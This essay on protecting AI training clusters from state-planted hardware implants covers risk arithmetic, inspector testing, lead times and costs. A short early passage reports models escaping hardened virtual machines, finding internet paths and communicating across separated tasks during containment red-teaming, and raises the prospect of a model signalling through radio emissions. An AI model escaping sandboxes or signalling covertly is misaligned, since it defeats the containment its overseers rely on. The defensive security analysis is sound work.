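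The change shows that a leading company can do frontier training offline, though not cheaply. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already reported that stricter research environments were adding great cost and delay.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new isolation barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. An implant with a network connection might be able to use the same paths, so closing them also helps against spies.

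Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against misbehaving models and against states to overlap substantially. One reason they give for shielding racks is that an advanced model might learn to send signals through a computer's radio emissions. But virtual machines and network rules have no effect on a transmitter soldered to a circuit board, so a company that has taken its training offline to contain its models still needs shielding, power filters and control over everything that leaves the building.

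## Estimating the remaining risk and choosing measures

No company can introduce shielding, guarded transport, inspection and training checks all at once, so it has to judge which would reduce its residual risk most. A rough model is enough for that. To do harm with hidden hardware, a state has to attempt it, place an implant in the right machines, get it past inspection and then achieve its aim:

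P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(placement) × P(escape) × P(aim)

### Theft and sabotage with invented numbers

The inputs below are invented and describe one state and one cluster of 12,500 servers over five years. Theft requires one implant in a critical server, while sabotage requires altering 60 servers to cause a serious delay. Each result column shows how the overall chance changes when one input moves from low to high and the others stay at their middle values.

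| Input | Theft: low, middle, high | Resulting chance of theft | Sabotage: low, middle, high | Resulting chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 5%, 30%, 80% | 0.06% to 0.96% | 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.04% to 0.43% |
| Placement | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.12% to 0.72% | 2%, 10%, 30% | 0.03% to 0.43% |
| Escape | 20%, 80%, 96% | 0.09% to 0.43% | 5%, 24%, 100% | 0.03% to 0.60% |
| Aim | 0.5%, 5%, 40% | 0.04% to 2.9% | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.05% to 0.29% |

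With the middle values, the chance of theft is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.36%, which is about one in 280. The chance of sabotage is 0.14%, or about one in 700.

For theft, the last step affects the risk estimate most. A thief might have a 40% chance of success if the cluster is connected to the internet, but only 0.5% if the company caps outgoing data, shields the racks and keeps encrypted copies of the weights out of reach. Inspection matters less because a random 5% sample will almost certainly miss a single implant.

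For sabotage, inspection matters most by a narrow margin, because the same sample will probably include at least one of 60 altered servers. The middle value of 24% allows for a one-in-five chance that the inspectors' methods can't detect the implant.

Doubling any input doubles the result, so these rankings depend on how wide each input's range is. A company should therefore use its own ranges and look for the widest one it can do something about. It has little control over whether a state makes an attempt, and good software security may even make a hardware attempt more likely by closing easier routes.

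### When one failure defeats several measures

Multiplying gives too hopeful an answer if the same event can defeat several steps. Suppose that, in the sabotage example, there is a 3% chance that the server maker is helping the attacker. The maker could place the implants easily, and could also supply false design files and reference samples, so placement and escape would both be close to certain. The chance of sabotage is then

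0.2 × (0.03 × 0.3 + 0.97 × 0.1 × 0.24 × 0.3) ≈ 0.32%.

That is more than twice the original figure, and over half of it comes from the 3% case. The company would gain more from a second source of reference samples than from a somewhat better X-ray machine.

Other failures can also defeat several measures together:

| What goes wrong | What fails with it | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| The server maker helps the attacker | Factory seals, parts lists, design files, reference samples from that factory | Outgoing cap, shielding, replaying training steps on another maker's servers |
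| An inspector works for the attacker | Photographs, X-rays, electrical measurements, seal records | Outgoing cap, shielding, replay |
| The reference sample contains the same implant | Every inspection that relies on the sample | Genuine design files, outgoing cap, shielding |
| The attacker controls the management network | Logs, alerts and any limits that staff set over that network | Physical inspection, shielding, a cap built into the cable |

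The last row is a particular problem in AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection. It also notes that buyers have little leverage because few vendors make the key AI hardware. So even a company that knows several of its measures depend on one supplier may be unable to change that.

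Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all other security mechanisms. This is true of protections inside the chip, such as encryption and memory isolation. But an altered chip can't make a slow cable carry more data, so measures outside the chip are valuable even if they seem to duplicate what the chip does.

RAND deals with dependence by requiring independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. The team tests each layer separately and treats the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. RAND requires eight layers at SL5 because the most capable states can keep finding unknown software flaws and unexpected methods of attack.

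If eight layers each have a 20% chance of failing and are independent, all eight fail about once in 390,000 attempts. If there is also a 1% chance that one event defeats them all, the chance of total failure rises to just over 1%. Three such layers with the same shared weakness would give 1.8%, so the other five lower the risk by only about 0.8 percentage points. Removing the shared weakness from all eight would return the risk to about one in 390,000.

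RAND doesn't specify the eight layers, and it would be hard to find that many against hidden hardware. Photographs, X-rays and impedance measurements aren't three independent layers if they all use one reference sample. Radio shielding and a cap on outgoing data aren't two layers either, because each blocks a route that the other leaves open. Against theft, there might be four layers on a generous count: guarded custody, inspection, encrypted connections between chips, and isolation. RAND's definition requires each layer to be able to stop a state on its own, and custody and inspection are too unreliable for that.

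A company can make its measures less dependent on each other without buying much. One group can choose which servers to inspect, a second can inspect them, and a third can keep the seal photographs and earlier measurements. Using equipment from different makers also helps, but the NIST text that Thiergart and colleagues build on warns that more variety makes systems harder to manage and can lead to mistakes.

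### Testing inspectors with planted parts

The chance that an implant escapes inspection is the easiest input to measure. A small team adds harmless parts to randomly chosen servers, keeps a sealed record of the parts' locations, and mixes these servers with others due for inspection. The inspectors know that tests happen but not when or where. Afterward, the team counts how many parts the inspectors missed and how many untouched servers they wrongly flagged.

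The planting team needs close supervision, because a real implant could pass for a test part. Someone outside the team should examine and number every part beforehand, and account for all of them before any server goes into use.

If the true miss rate is m, inspectors find all n parts with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

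m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a test detects all 30 tampered parts, it shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 9.5%. A few misses raise that limit quickly.

| Parts planted | Parts missed | Highest likely miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The tests take little work. Inspecting 30 servers at eight working hours each takes 240 hours, and the company might have inspected these servers anyway.

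However, a state's implant may be much harder to find than the test parts. The calculation treats both as coming from the same mixture of designs, but a state can study the usual inspection methods and build an implant to defeat them. An implant added during manufacture leaves none of the scratches or fresh solder that might reveal a part added later. Inspectors may also search more carefully during a period of frequent tests than after two years without a real find.

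The number of designs matters as well as the number of parts. If the 30 parts come in only five designs and inspectors find them all, the test covers only five ways of hiding something, so by the same formula up to 45% of similar designs could still escape detection. Thirty designs with one copy of each would be a much better test.

The best test parts would come from outside specialists who know exactly how the company inspects its servers. RAND already advises something similar for testing software and networks. From SL3, it recommends a well-funded external team with access to the system's design and code, and from SL4, a team with experience of foreign intelligence services. Nevo proposes that a US government agency maintain facilities for testing physical and electronic attacks on AI hardware. Such a facility could also measure how often inspectors find parts designed to evade inspection,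 which few companies could do well alone.

### What to start first

A measure that takes three years and can't be added later has to start before one that takes three months, even if the quicker one does more good. The lead times below are rough judgments.

| Measure | Lead time | Can a company add it later? | Input it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features, such as tamper protection and encrypted connections | Several years | Only by buying new chips | Aim |
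| Buildings with shielding, filtered power and distance from outsiders | Two years or more | Partly, at high cost and with the hall out of use | Aim |
| Custody, including purchase terms, couriers and late allocation | Months | Only for new deliveries | Placement |
| Inspection | Months | Yes, if the company has design files and reference samples | Escape |
| Checks on training, such as replay | Weeks to months | Yes | Aim, for sabotage |

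Chips come first because their security features have to be settled before manufacturing starts. If it takes three years from agreeing on a feature to receiving chips in large numbers, a company that wants them by the end of 2029 has to agree on the feature by the end of 2026. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a buyer can't gain influence over a chipmaker's plans retroactively.

Next, a company should plan its buildings. It doesn't have to install every shielded rack at the start, but it should leave space for them, separate the cooling and power systems, and design the network so that all outgoing data passes through one narrow link. IAPS notes that some protections have to be in place from the beginning.

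Custody can be improved quickly, but only for future deliveries. Better custody now cannot rule out tampering with a server that already spent a month in an unguarded warehouse. Contract terms that give the buyer design files and reference samples also belong in the first purchase, because the buyer has much less bargaining power after paying.

This limits what a company can achieve by waiting. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives an activation time of three to six months. In six months a company could start replaying training steps and perhaps inspect every server, but it couldn't replace the chips or rebuild the halls. Any implants that arrived in servers bought under ordinary rules would also still be in the cluster. The option is therefore useful against hidden hardware only if the company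 starts guarding its deliveries well before it activates SL5.

The SL5 Task Force thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 is in place. In the meantime, a company could start with a smaller facility that only runs finished models. Nevo suggests that such pilot sites could also be used in an emergency to house models that turn out to need protection after training.

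### Costs and government help

Published cost estimates are scarce. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 facilities covers whole data centers, so it doesn't show how much the security adds to the cost. At $30,000 each, the 500,000 accelerators in a one-gigawatt site would alone cost $15 billion.

The measures aimed at hidden hardware look affordable by comparison. In the example cluster, with $3 billion of accelerators, inspecting every server would cost about $12 million in labor. Replaying 1% of training steps would use about $6 million of accelerator time a year, or $30 million over five years. Together, inspection and replay would cost 1.4% of the price of the accelerators. Isolation probably costs more, mainly because it slows down researchers, but nobody has published a good estimate of that.

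A company may still spend too little, because others would bear much of the harm. In the theft example, isolation that lowers the attacker's chance of achieving its aim from 5% to 0.5% cuts the overall risk from 0.36% to about 0.04%. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The reduction is worth about $3 million to the company but $68 million in total. If the measure costs $30 million, it makes sense for the country but not for the company, unless it also protects against other kinds of theft. Nevo adds that a company which invests heavily in security can fall behind competitors that don't.

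In the IFP essay, Nevo therefore calls for a two-to-three-year government program, with the White House coordinating the agencies. It would fund hardware research, create lists of trusted suppliers, and lead to full-scale facilities that the government owns and private partners help operate, like the US national laboratories. It would also speed up security clearances for key company staff so that intelligence agencies could warn them about specific threats.

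IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, makes four main proposals: a security standard for AI data centers, government-funded research, sharing information about incidents and near misses, and moving the supply of key components out of China. For research, it suggests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, appoint two new program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. Work on a standard has since begun. NIST's July draft lists insiders and silent data corruption among the threats, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, but doesn't cover the supply chain.

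Information sharing may be the best value of these proposals. The Americans found the bugs in their Moscow typewriters only after a friendly government had found a bug in its own equipment. Suppose five companies buy servers from the same compromised factory, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding an implant. If they share what they find, the chance that all five learn of the implant is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Companies don't always volunteer such information. IAPS reports that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

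Companies can't issue clearances or collect foreign intelligence, so they would need government help with both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some protections for research ideas might also need government support and years of preparation. Government involvement wouldn't solve everything, though, and IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

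### Whether other defenses should come first

A security chief with a limited budget could reasonably spend none of it on defending against hidden hardware yet, because a spy who can copy model weights from a researcher's computer doesn't need an implant. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware.

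The arithmetic supports this view. If insiders, software attacks and hidden hardware are independent routes with chances p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

With invented chances of 20% for insiders, 30% for software and 1% for hardware, the total risk is 44.6%. Eliminating the hardware risk lowers the total only to 44%, while halving the software risk lowers it to about 33%. Once the company has cut the insider and software risks to 1% each, the total is 3%, and hardware accounts for a third of it.

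RAND largely agrees about the order. It advises companies to have mature versions of the measures at one level before investing in the next, and its experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic security is important. They disagreed much more about which advanced measures matter most, so no expert consensus justifies putting hardware inspection ahead of, say, limiting who can read the weights.

But RAND makes an exception for companies that need to reach several levels within a few years. They should identify the advanced measures that take longest and start them alongside the basic ones. RAND also warns that extra spending on defenses against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another. A company that works only on insider threats and software security for the next three years may do that well and still have chips that lack tamper protection, halls that can't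 hold shielded racks, and no knowledge of who handled its servers.

The two sides compete for less money than it seems. Isolation, two-person access and limits on outgoing data also protect against insiders and hackers. Replay also finds accelerators with ordinary faults, which can justify its cost even if no state attempts sabotage. The early work on chips and purchasing is mostly negotiation, though the features may raise the price.

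The objection is therefore convincing for measures a company can add quickly, but not for those with long lead times. A company with weak passwords and too many people who can read the weights should spend most of this year's security budget on those problems. It should still put its requirements into the next chip agreement, building plan and server contract. It should also begin inspecting the few servers that hold keys, but can leave X-raying the other 12,000 until later.
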